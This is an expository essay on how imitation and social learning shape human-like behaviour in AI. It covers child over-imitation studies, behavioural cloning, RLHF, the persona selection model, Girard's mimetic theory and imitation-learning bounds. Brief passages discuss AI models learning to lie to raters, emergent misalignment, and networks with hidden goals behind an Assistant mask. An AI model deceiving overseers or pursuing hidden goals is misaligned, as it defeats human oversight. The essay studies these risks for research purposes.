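# Imitation and social learning as the source of human-like social behaviour in AI

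## What imitation and social learning mean, in people and in machines

Imitation means doing what one has seen another do. Psychologists treat it as one form of social learning, which is any learning that depends on observing or interacting with others. People learn languages, trades, table manners and many of their moral habits this way. Engineers have used imitation to train machines for decades, and much of the behaviour of the language models behind today's chat assistants comes from it. Developers first train a large neural network to predict text, mostly written by people, and then adjust it using examples of good answers and human judgements of its output. Systems trained this way apologise, bargain and return favours much as people do.

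It is harder to say how far the resemblance goes. Someone who learned honesty from her parents usually stays honest when she changes jobs or when a friend rephrases a question. We don't yet know whether a machine's copied honesty lasts in the same way or, more broadly, whether copying people is a workable route to aligned AI, meaning AI that acts as the people it serves would want. Both answers depend on what the learner takes from the person it copies.

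### Action, goal and desire

Suppose a customer who owes eight euros hands over two ten-euro notes that are stuck together, thinking they are one. While a trainee watches, the cashier notices, peels the notes apart, taps the counter twice out of habit, and hands back the second note with two euros in change.

The trainee might copy the action: peel the notes apart, hand one back. She might instead copy the goal, which is that the customer leaves having paid eight euros. In that case she will also know what to do when a card terminal charges eighty, although none of the movements she saw will help her there. Or she might take over the desire for the goal. Then she cares whether customers pay only what they owe, looks for overpayments that nobody has pointed out, and puts up with some trouble to correct them. (The French theorist René Girard made the copying of desires the centre of his account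 of human conduct, under the name mimetic desire.)

A person can recognise someone's goal without sharing it, as a detective does when he works out what a pickpocket is after. Ordinarily, an observer could not tell which of the three the trainee has learned, because she hands back the note in each case. The difference appears only when circumstances change, for instance when the payment is of a new kind or when being honest would leave her worse off.

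### How children learn from others

Research on children and apes similarly distinguishes actions from results. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) use "imitation" for learning some part of the form of an act, so that the learner produces a recognisable copy of it, and "emulation" for reproducing the act's result by whatever means the learner finds. An emulator has to understand which steps cause the result, while an imitator can succeed without knowing this if the copy is good enough.

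Their experiment used a puzzle box with a hole in the top, under a bolt, and another in the front, behind a small door. A reward lay at the bottom of a tube that only the front hole reached. A demonstrator hit the bolt with a metal tool, removed the bolt and pushed the tool into the top hole, where it struck a barrier. She then opened the door, put the tool into the front hole and drew out the reward. The box came in two versions, one with opaque walls and one with clear walls through which anyone could see that the tool could not reach the reward from the top. Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries watched three demonstrations before their first attempt, and then made three attempts with each box. The researchers counted how many of each learner's tool insertions went into the top hole.

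| Learners | Box they met first | Useless insertions, opaque box (median) | Useless insertions, clear box (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Opaque | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees | Clear | 8% | 0% |
| Children | Opaque | 71% | 80% |
| Children | Clear | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see what it did, and mostly skipped it when they could. Those that began with the clear box kept skipping the step with the opaque one, apparently because they applied what they had seen. The children copied the step with both boxes, with no statistically significant differences between them. The groups were small, with six chimpanzees or eight children for each order of boxes, but the contrast is large.

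Children probably don't copy irrelevant steps out of ignorance, since Horner and Whiten point to earlier studies in which children of this age could tell relevant steps from irrelevant ones. Eagerness to please explains at most part of the copying. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, so in the main experiment she left the room, told each child that she could not see what they did, and hid the camera, but the children still copied. Horner and Whiten suspect that children pay more attention to people's actions than to the results, and that they assume a repeated, deliberate action has a purpose. They contrast their result with a 2001 experiment by Want and Harris, in which the demonstrator said "Oops" after a wrong move and three-year-olds left that move out.

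Copying visibly useless actions is now called over-imitation. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies of it in *'Over-imitation'* (2019). They restrict the term to actions whose uselessness the learner could perceive, which excludes the opaque box, where copying everything is sensible. They also warn that a playful laboratory, where wasted effort has no consequences and an adult seems to be teaching something, may produce more over-imitation than daily life does. But the laboratory setting cannot fully explain the behaviour. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate, posing as a visitor, work it in front of people who did not know they were in an experiment. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied every useless step.

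Hoehl and colleagues distinguish two uses of imitation: learning how things work, and getting on with people and showing that one belongs. Tapping a box may have no practical effect and still be the way a group does things. Who demonstrates the action sometimes matters too. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children imitated prosocial and antisocial models equally, and came to prefer the prosocial ones only once they knew that the task had more than one solution.

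In 2016 Stefanie Keupp and four colleagues reported that preschoolers copy useless actions selectively, taking material costs into account. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this finding with its own experiments, in which language-model agents went on copying useless habits under a penalty. The children's selectivity is evidence against the idea that they simply mistake the useless step for a necessary one. If they believed the step released the reward, they should perform it as long as the reward was worth the material cost, but if they regard it as a custom, they can decide to skip it when that cost is too high. Children who have been told of a particular goal, such as building a tower, still sometimes follow the demonstrated steps even at a considerable material cost.

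### How machines learn from people

Machine learning researchers generally define imitation much as psychologists do. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as a way for an agent to acquire a policy from records of an expert's behaviour. An agent is a system that acts in some environment, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The expert may be a person, several people, or another program.

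Behavioural cloning is the simplest version. An engineer collects $N$ pairs, each consisting of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took in it. The system's policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, and training sets them so as to maximise the average log-probability of what the demonstrator did:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

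The logarithm heavily penalises a policy for giving very low probability to something the demonstrator did, and a probability of zero would score minus infinity. *Beyond Mimicry* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues, 2026) expresses the same idea as minimising an error between the demonstrator's action and the system's. The two forms agree when the error is the negative log-probability.

If seventy of a hundred cashiers in the stuck-notes situation return the extra note and thirty keep it, a system that returns it with probability $p$ scores $0.7 \log p + 0.3 \log(1-p)$. With natural logarithms, the score is −0.76 at $p = 0.9$, −0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and −0.61 at $p = 0.7$, which is the maximum. So a well-trained clone keeps the customer's money three times in ten. It reproduces the mixture of conduct in its data, and the formula doesn't mark either choice as better. If the records include the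 two taps on the counter, the clone learns them along with the refund, because cashiers did both. The result looks like a child's over-imitation, but the clone needs no idea of custom or belonging to produce it.

Cloning also works poorly in unfamiliar situations. The records cover only situations the demonstrators encountered, and a small mistake can take the system outside them, where its next action is more likely to be wrong and can lead it further astray. Gavenski and colleagues list these compounding errors among the main failures of systems that replay stored actions. (They call such replay "emulation", almost the reverse of what Horner and Whiten mean by the word. Here "emulation" has the psychologists' meaning.) Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis put more weight on the strengths of imitation. A trained policy can respond sensibly to new cases that share the structure of old ones, and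 training is usually faster than learning by trial and error. They agree that an imitator is generally not meant to surpass its expert.

Some systems are given only the results of actions. The record might show the contents of the till and of the customer's hand before and after the sale, but not the cashier's movements, and the system must find actions that lead from the first state to the second. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call this implicit imitation. It is the form of machine imitation closest to emulation, although a system can closely follow an expert's sequence of states without any sign of which state mattered.

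Pre-training, the first phase in building a language model, is behavioural cloning applied to writers. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one) the writer wrote, and the objective is the one above, summed over a very large number of tokens. Each document shows only the token its author chose at each point, so the spread of probabilities over other tokens comes from pooling many authors.

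The demonstrator in this case is the writer, who is seldom the cashier. What the model learns about the stuck notes comes from novels, court reports, advice columns, jokes, and boasts on internet forums. Some of these writers describe what they did, some what they would like others to believe they did, and some what an invented character did. People also rarely write about ordinary, correct transactions. A model could therefore match its texts perfectly and still misjudge how often real cashiers return the money. It also learns that the answer depends on the surrounding text. The cashier is likely to return the note after the opening of a children's story, but may well pocket it after the opening of a crime novel. Researchers use the word persona for a character, with traits and aims, that a model can simulate in this way, such as the honest cashier or the thief.

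Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from behaviour, but it tries to recover the goal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a change from how the expert acts to why. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward, a number that scores outcomes, and strengthens whatever behaviour increases it. The inverse method looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would make sense. Engineers can then train a new policy on the recovered reward, possibly for conditions the expert never faced, and the policy may outperform the expert.

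Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The cashier may return the note because she cares about the customer or because she fears the camera over the till. Suppose that under either motive she would return it 95 times in 100 while the camera is running. Watching her then can't show which motive she has. Suppose also that with the camera broken, a caring cashier would still return the note 95 times in 100, but a fearful one only 20 times. A single return would then multiply the odds that she cares by 95/20, or almost five. The evidence about motive comes from the unusual cases, which a set of demonstrations is likely to lack. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, so the method always needs a further assumption about which explanations to prefer. Even a correct inference only tells the system what the goal is, as the detective knows the pickpocket's goal, and someone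 must still train the system to pursue it.

Post-training is the phase that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and it usually begins with more cloning, this time of model answers. These establish the Assistant, the persona that answers the user. Then comes learning from human approval. The model produces two answers to a request, a person picks the better one, and after many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts the choices. A common form gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

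$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. They measure the drift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

The example of the stuck notes shows how much this differs from cloning. Suppose that, as before, the starting model has the assistant at the till return the note 70 times in 100, and that 95 raters in 100 prefer the answer in which the assistant returns it. The two answers' scores differ by the natural logarithm of 95/5, about 2.9. If the penalty has a weight of one, the best policy multiplies the old odds of 7 to 3 by 19, so the assistant returns the note about 98 times in 100. With no penalty, the assistant would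 always return it. People often approve of better conduct than they practise, so training on their approval can make a system behave better than its demonstrators do on average.

Reinforcement learning can also teach the assistant to lie. If raters see only the assistant's report of the transaction, a claim that the note was returned earns the same score whether or not it is true, and training reinforces the claim. Cloning would produce that lie about as often as people do in comparable records, while under reinforcement learning its frequency depends on the score it earns.

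### Four ways an acquired preference can be unstable

Here, "preference" means a pattern of choice and does not imply that a system feels anything. A copied preference is a pattern that a system shows because it was trained on the choices or words of others. The shop assistant's habit of returning overpayments would be an example. Such a habit can be fragile in several ways, and being robust in one way does not guarantee being robust in another.

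A system's apparent preference can change with the wording of a question. "Should the assistant return the ten euros?" and "May the assistant keep the ten euros?" describe the same choice, as do two versions of a questionnaire that list the options in opposite orders. If the system favours returning the money in one version and keeping it in the other, its answers are closer to a reaction to phrasing than a preference about money. Testers can check for this, without altering the system, by asking the same question in many different ways and comparing the answers.

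Changes across contexts and personas are harder to judge, because some are legitimate. A system that learns that the second note is counterfeit has reason to act differently, and one that voices a thief in a play should sound like a thief. Behaviour is unstable when it changes for no relevant reason. For example, the assistant might return the money in English but keep it in Portuguese. It might also stop returning the money when a long conversation about unpaid rent comes before the sale, or when someone gives it the name and manner of a cynical trader while it is still in charge of a real till. Pre-training is likely to produce some dependence of this kind.

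Instability under later training is a change in a system's behaviour after that same system is trained further. Suppose a retailer trains the assistant further on sales transcripts to sell more extended warranties. Although this training does not address overpayments, it may weaken or remove the assistant's habit of returning them. Testing for this requires training the system and comparing its choices before and after. Stability is not always desirable, because if the habit were bad, its developers would want further training to remove it easily.

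Finally, a system may drop a preference after reflecting on it. Suppose the assistant returns ten-euro notes but routinely rounds small sums in the shop's favour, then notices the inconsistency, either on its own or because a user points it out. It might stop rounding, or it might equally decide that the refunds were the mistake and stop those. People revise their values in this way too, and in a system that keeps learning after its release, such a conclusion could shape all its later conduct. This is hard to test for, because a model trained on human writing has seen thousands of passages in which someone reconsiders a principle and then keeps or drops it. When the model produces another such passage, it may be imitating the reconsideration as well.

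## Theories of how copying people produces social conduct

A clone that refunds a customer seven times in ten has copied how often people do so. To predict what it will do in a situation missing from its records, we need an idea of what else it copied. It might have copied a sense of what people in a given position do, a whole character, or a desire, and there is a theory for each. Researchers who build language models proposed the first two theories, and the third comes from René Girard, who began by studying novels.

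### Doing what someone like me would do

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes one mechanism for the conduct of both people and language models, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes it more fully. The group, most of whose members work at Google DeepMind, treats a person as if there were a language model in the brain. A person growing up in a culture stores a great many patterns of how things usually go, as a language model does in pre-training. In any situation, the person predicts what someone like them would do next, and then does it. The researchers express this as a question taken from James March and Johan Olsen's work on organisations: "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They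 don't claim that people literally talk to themselves in this way, and they think one should judge such a theory by its usefulness.

In their model, memory holds records of past events as sentences, and a pattern-completion network, written $p$, continues any text in a likely way. Each decision takes place in a workspace, a list of sentences that grows as the person decides. The list starts with an observation $o$. Each further item $z$ is either a retrieved memory or an answer from the network, and the action $a$ comes last:

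$$a \sim p(\cdot \mid o, z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the network draws the action at random, using the probabilities it gives to the possible continuations. Leibo and colleagues work through a small decision by a woman called Alice:

1. Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table, and a sentence to that effect enters the workspace.
2. The observation serves as a search query, and memory supplies two relevant records: Alice is hungry, and she likes apples.
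3. A template turns the list into a prompt that ends by asking what Alice does next.
4. The network continues the prompt. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple, so she eats it.
5. The whole sequence goes into memory, where it can affect later decisions.

Alice never compares the value of an apple with the value of a banana. If she also remembers that her friend Bob has just asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would probably influence her more than Bob's request, and she would recall it in many other situations involving apples. If the banana were replaced with a plate, she would not need a memory that plates are inedible, because that is part of the network's general knowledge. If she first asks how long it is until her next meal and learns that there is a feast in an hour, she may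 well eat nothing. The researchers expect these continuations but did not measure them.

Before choosing, Alice can also ask what kind of situation this is and what kind of person she is, and she adds both answers to the list. As a guest she takes the apple, while as a greengrocer she weighs it and names a price. On this account, even careful calculation is a learned script for setting out the options, working out their consequences and picking the best. Economists follow this script because their teachers taught it and their reviewers reject papers that violate it.

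Much expertise seems not to need that script. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Hadza bow makers by Harris and colleagues. The expert makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices by saying, for example, that this was the Hadza way. The bows still work well, and hunting with them provides most of the meat in the Hadza diet. Faithful copying here preserves useful steps that nobody can explain, unlike the useless steps the children copied at the clear puzzle box.

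### How disapproval makes a norm

A pattern of behaviour is not a norm just because many people follow it. Leibo and colleagues first define a convention, which is behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and give a test for it. Suppose the trainee cashier remembers ten occasions on which colleagues found notes stuck together and returned the extra one. Her memory is then edited so that the colleague pocketed the note on some fraction $f$ of those occasions. If she becomes more likely to keep the money as $f$ grows, she is sensitive to precedent. If the edit makes no difference, something else explains her honesty.

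A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval. In this theory it works mainly as information. Formally, observing a sanction switches which of two actions the actor is more likely to choose. Suppose the trainee would keep the note with probability 0.6, but the probability falls to 0.2 after she hears a customer call another cashier a thief for doing so, even though nobody has punished her. The original example is a friend's remark that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears it, but the listener learns what people expect of someone in that office.

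The formula alone includes too many cases. A colleague's remark that the camera over the till is working again might change the trainee's choice just as much without expressing disapproval. The verbal definition has to exclude such cases. The theory adds that people learn from those around them which signals count as approval.

A norm exists when people who are mostly strangers share a convention of sanctioning certain behaviour. Returning overpayments is a norm if people in general think badly of cashiers who keep them, but a family's way of celebrating birthdays is not, however strictly the family keeps to it. Precedent upholds both the behaviour and the disapproval, so one dissenter changes little, but a group of dissenters can change a lot. In a 2018 experiment by Centola and colleagues, which Leibo's group cites, a minority brought everyone over to its convention once it exceeded about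 a quarter of the group.

How long a norm lasts in an individual depends on where it is stored. A rule in memory works only when the person recalls it, and she can argue herself out of it. Repeated use gradually moves the pattern into the network's weights, the adjustable numbers set by training, where it works without being recalled. Leibo and colleagues expect repetition to change such a habit and argument to have little effect on it. They compare this with language models, whose behaviour changes more robustly when their weights are changed than when an instruction is added to the prompt. If they are right, an AI shop assistant trained to give refunds should keep giving them when someone argues cleverly for keeping the money, but lose the habit after training on enough transcripts in which cashiers keep it.

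People can even use reflection to defend a habit. In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues (2017), people tended to misread figures about gun control when the correct reading went against their politics, and being good with numbers could make it easier to explain the figures away. Leibo's group takes this to mean that political identity shapes people's reasoning from the start.

In the theory, no preference holds regardless of context. A taste for rock music is a completion based on memories, company and what the person believes about themselves, so it changes when those change. The researchers count this as an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning, which ordinarily assumes that one fixed reward explains all of a person's choices. That assumption fails when a listener moves from rock to electronic music.

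Proponents of the pattern-completion theory also claim that it is simpler than its rivals. Theories of rational choice must assume that people maximise something and then specify what, while pattern completion needs only one mechanism. But most of the explanation depends on the trained network, which already contains a culture's habits. The theory's proponents accept that they explain less about how culture began or how children acquire it. Almost any act would be a likely completion of some context, so the theory can fit a wide range of behaviour after the fact. In its favour, nobody picks the network's contents to suit a particular result, and anyone can run a language model and compare its choices with people's.

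In 2024 Leibo and colleagues argued that the most powerful AI systems had come from imitating human language rather than from reinforcement learning. Such a system already has the common sense to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper when cleaning a room, and when it fails, it seems to lose track of its role. But developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards success and can produce conduct that no person in the same position shows. A theory about completing human patterns doesn't explain where that conduct comes from.

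### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explain an AI assistant's behaviour through the character it simulates. They start from the observation that predicting text requires predicting people. In one example, a pre-trained model is given the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The model continues with David giving a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of David's ambition and of what Linda doesn't know. Pre-training therefore teaches the model to simulate many personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, one can predict the system's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

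Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea behind the persona selection model is new. Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus discussed language models as simulating agents in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues described them as engaging in role-play in 2023. Leibo's group uses the same idea, since Alice in their model is an actor playing Alice. The two theories differ mainly in emphasis. In the theory of appropriateness, the part changes with the situation, while the persona selection model is mainly about the default character that results from post-training. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to talk about that character's beliefs and wishes, as people talk about Hamlet's, without attributing them to the network that simulates it. In their model, assistants sometimes describe themselves as human because many of the available personas are human.

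On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose the starting model assigns a probability to each of three possible characters, and a training example then shows the Assistant billing a customer for a service they never bought, without telling them. Bayes' rule multiplies each character's prior probability by the probability that the character would do this, then rescales the results to add up to one.

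| Character | Before | Chance of padding the bill | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Careless | 8% | 2% | 21% |
| Cheat | 2% | 25% | 67% |

If the careful character keeps a customer's stuck note 2 times in 100, the careless one 10 times and the cheat 90 times, the system keeps the note about 4% of the time before training and about 62% afterwards, although the example had nothing to do with banknotes. (Real training moves in much smaller steps, over many examples.) But if the user had asked for a padded bill so that new staff could practise spotting errors, all three characters might have complied equally often, and training would have left their proportions unchanged. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

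The model thus predicts that traits change together. Further training on sales transcripts should not affect the refund habit if the salespeople are honest, but should weaken it if they pressure confused customers, even when no transcript mentions a refund. The model also bears on how developers should keep instructions confidential, because training an assistant to deny that it has any favours a character who lies, while training it to say that it cannot reveal them does not.

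The conversation can also shift the character, because post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants and the context gives further evidence about which one is speaking. After many examples of the Assistant agreeing to everything, an obliging character becomes more likely, and the system may grant a request it would normally refuse.

The model's predictions depend on numbers that nobody has measured. If cheats start at 0.1% and careless assistants at 9.9%, the same padded bill leaves 63% careless and 8% cheats. A supporter could therefore explain a near absence of dishonesty after such training almost as easily as widespread dishonesty. The model predicts the direction of change more firmly. The share of cheats rises in both versions, so training should make a system more dishonest, even if only slightly. Marks and colleagues point to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow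 fault such as insecure code leads to broader misconduct.

### Whether the character is all there is

Even a complete understanding of the Assistant might not be enough to predict how the system will behave. Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant is the system's only source of agency. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring those states about. On one view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. On the opposite view, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. People who discuss this view call such a network a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

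There are intermediate possibilities. Suppose developers train a system to keep users engaged, and the network learns to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas did. Or a second human-like persona might be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays a role, and might change how the Assistant behaves to suit its own ends. Bad behaviour could also come from the story, if the network is continuing one in which a helpful machine later turns bad.

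In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. The model was to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin landed heads, or write a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. It continued the message with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. The researchers tried 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model tends to choose with each of five it tends to avoid, and swapping which task went with heads. The post-trained model systematically favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the pre-trained model behind it typically gave that result about 50% of the time.

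The network was predicting the user's words, not the Assistant's, yet a preference from post-training still affected the text. The network may have acquired the preference itself, it may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may affect whatever the network writes. The coin-flip results don't show which explanation is right. They are evidence against the strict view that post-training only selects among characters and leaves a pure predictor otherwise unchanged, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong. They also report that post-trained models usually write much as pre-trained ones do when the text isn't in chat format, which is evidence against the idea that the network constantly pursues goals of its own.

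One reason to expect the characters to supply most of the agency is that pre-training has already built machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, and further training tends to adapt what exists, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses. But agency doesn't require a persona. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, without human games to copy. More reinforcement learning therefore gives a language model more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account predicted assistants' behaviour no worse during 2025 than before, even though post-training grew substantially that year. They think it could still become much less useful, in which case the system might not be stable even if the Assistant character was.

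### Wanting what others want

Girard developed his theory of mimetic desire from novels by Cervantes, Stendhal, Flaubert, Proust and Dostoevsky. In this theory, every desire involves a person, an object, and a model whose interest made the object attractive. Whether copying leads to rivalry depends on how close the model is. A student who wants to write fugues because Bach wrote them will never compete with Bach. But if she wants a particular scholarship because her flatmate does, the flatmate is both her model and her obstacle. In *René Girard and Mimetic Theory*, Gifford calls the first kind of copying external and describes the second as two hands reaching for the same thing.

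The flatmate may then begin to copy her, and each one's effort makes the scholarship seem more valuable to the other. Eventually, beating the other matters more to each of them than the money. Girard thought such rivalries spread until a whole group was close to violence, and that early human groups avoided it by joining to kill a single victim, the scapegoat. He traced religion, ritual and the first prohibitions to these killings.

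Girard's theory predicts that people's wants will change when they change the company they keep, or when the people they copy start to want something else. It also predicts that people who copy the same person will come to want the same things, and will quarrel if those things are scarce. Girard doesn't regard copying as bad in itself, since it also makes learning and cooperation possible.

Girard's theory has had little testing for one so broad. His evidence consists largely of readings of novels, myths, rituals and scripture. Gifford, who advocates the theory, reports that many biblical scholars and anthropologists have disputed at least some of the examples and rejected the claim to universality. The account of scapegoating is especially hard to test because it holds that myths conceal the original murder. A myth that includes a murder therefore supports the theory, but a myth without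 one doesn't count against it, since the murder may have been concealed.

Gifford also cites scientific work in support, including research on mirror neurons and infant imitation, and *Perspectives on Imitation*, a two-volume collection from 2005 that he believes confirms Girard's basic intuitions while barely mentioning him. This research concerns imitation in general. A child who copies useless taps on a puzzle box is copying actions, and she doesn't necessarily want the reward because the demonstrator wanted it. Ordinary learning can also look like mimetic desire, as when someone joins a queue outside a restaurant because they have concluded that the food is good. To confirm Girard, an experiment would have to show that a person's desire for an object grows when they have learned nothing new about it.

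Some writers have nonetheless extended the theory to machines. *Computational Scapegoats*, an article on the production of large language models, describes their training as mimetic because it copies human patterns to produce unsurprising text. The article argues that this approach contradicts itself at the limit, because people want to build AI partly out of a sense of lack. A complete copy of a human mind would include that lack, which would defeat some of the purposes people have for AI, such as superintelligence. The article proposes that humans and machines learn side by side without being expected to become alike. Gifford goes further and suggests that some machines already have something close to intelligent desire. Both arguments depend on how much human desire a model acquires by copying what people write.

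### Whether copied words carry a desire

Suppose the training text includes writing by thousands of people who want a flat with a balcony, and by others who are afraid of heights. A network can perfectly predict what both groups write without having any tendency to obtain or avoid balconies itself, because it only has to represent what the writers want.

The coin-flip results fit this reading but don't prove it. The pre-trained model's training text surely includes many people who would be horrified at the poisoning of a city, yet the model gave roughly even odds. Even odds are also the correct forecast for a fair coin, whatever outcome the forecaster wants. The skew that appeared after post-training is therefore more informative. It resembles wishful thinking, and pre-training on human text had not produced it.

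An AI system that learns by copying people's words can still come to copy their choices indirectly. If post-training selects a character who wants customers to pay only what they owe, and developers give the system a till to run, it may look for overpayments. It would then have copied a preference, like a trainee who had picked up the same desire from a cashier.

Two AI agents competing for the same resource show mimetic desire, in Girard's sense, only if one agent's interest increases the other's. Agents built on the same model might compete for the same hour of cheap computing time because they had the same training, just as two strangers might both want the last umbrella in a shop because it is raining. To test for mimetic desire, an experimenter could offer an agent two equally useful data sets and record which it chooses and how much of its budget it will pay. The agent would then watch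 another agent pursue one of the data sets because it likes the blue label, which has no bearing on the data's usefulness. If the observer then bid more for that data set, and kept doing so after the other agent left, Girard's account would gain some support. If the observer wrote envious sentences but bid the same as before, it would have copied only the language of envy.

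## What has been proved about imitation and about how long learned conduct lasts

Anyone who deploys a machine that imitates people needs to know how far its behaviour can stray from human behaviour and how long the resemblance will last. Several proofs put limits on both, but each rests on assumptions, some of which are far from how companies build chat assistants.

### Small errors in a long task

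Suppose a shop manager closes the till every evening in 100 steps, and a machine learns to copy her from records of many evenings. In the situations those records cover, the machine makes a wrong move in 1% of steps on average. The manager never miscounts the cash, so the records don't show what to do after a miscount, and the machine could then do anything. Each step that goes wrong counts as one error.

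Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a clone has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the demonstrator's own situations, its total loss over $T$ steps is at most $T^2\varepsilon$ higher than the demonstrator's. Until its first mistake, the clone meets only situations that the demonstrator could have met. The chance that it makes any mistake is therefore at most the sum of its error rates over the $T$ steps, or $T\varepsilon$. A mistake can add loss on at most $T$ steps, which gives the other factor of $T$.

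For the till, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is every step of the procedure, so it guarantees nothing. Average damage can be lower than the bound but still serious. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of a slip, and a slip ruins that step and all later ones, the machine ruins about 37 of the 100 steps on average. In a ten-step procedure it would ruin about half a step on average, so making the task ten times as long increases the damage about seventyfold. A machine that recovered immediately after each slip would ruin only one step in 100 on average.

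Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, therefore had the demonstrator teach the machine how to recover from mistakes. In their algorithm, DAgger, the machine works through the task itself, though the demonstrator's action sometimes replaces its own. The manager then states what she would have done in each situation that came up, including miscounts. The machine retrains on these corrections and the data from all earlier rounds, then tries again. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes this as training a policy to succeed on every trajectory seen so far.

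DAgger's extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, apart from a term that doesn't grow with the length of the task, $T$. The error rate in situations that the machine itself gets into is $\varepsilon$, and $u$ is the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If a miscount takes five steps to put right, the bound for the till is 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5. The proof uses "no-regret" learners, which over many rounds do nearly as well on average as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Since each round's data come from the machine's own attempts, at least one of its policies must do well in the situations which that policy creates.

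In tests on two video games, a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods. But it can't help with mistakes that nobody can repair. If a mistake ruins the rest of the evening even when the manager takes over, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the bound returns to 100. The method also needs a manager with time to comment on many evenings that went badly.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning is often better than Ross and Bagnell's squared bound suggests. That bound is correct, but it starts from an error rate per step. Foster and colleagues start from the number of complete demonstrations and look at how often the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run.

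Suppose, as a simplified case, that the manager always does the same thing in the same situation, and the machine must choose among 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is hers. It discards every candidate that ever differs from her in the recorded evenings. A candidate that would depart from her on more than 1% of evenings has a probability below $0.99^n$ of matching her on all $n$ recorded evenings. After 1,150 evenings, the chance that any such candidate is left is below 1%. The machine then almost certainly departs from her on at most one evening in 100, so its expected extra cost is at most 1. The number of steps matters only because it limits how much a bad evening can cost, so the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, not to its square.

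Foster and colleagues prove a general version for cloning with the logarithmic objective, which is also used in pre-training. The result holds because the log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the whole run. They also show that, without further assumptions, asking the demonstrator for corrections can't improve on this in the worst case. Their result requires the demonstrator's policy to be among those the machine can learn. The same policy must also apply at every step, because a separate rule for each step would multiply the number of candidate policies and restore the squared growth. When the demonstrator's choices vary, as writers' choices do, the error generally shrinks more slowly with more demonstrations.

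### An imitator that asks for help

These results assume that each evening is a fresh start, but in a running business a mistake may be permanent. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) present what they describe as the first formal results for an imitator whose environment never resets.

Their imitator starts with many possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches her. At each step it considers the leading models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and with whatever probability is left over it asks the demonstrator to act instead. In the case of the stuck banknotes from the first section, two leading models might disagree as follows:

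| | Return the note | Keep the note | Ask the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A of the manager | 95% | 5% | – |
| Model B of the manager | 60% | 40% | – |
| The imitator | 60% | 5% | 35% |

If model A is correct, the manager also keeps the note 5% of the times the imitator asks her. The customer then loses the note 6.75% of the time, 1.35 times as often as with the manager alone. This factor is one plus the probability of asking. As long as the true model is among the leaders, no act's probability can rise by more than this factor, so an act that she would never perform remains impossible.

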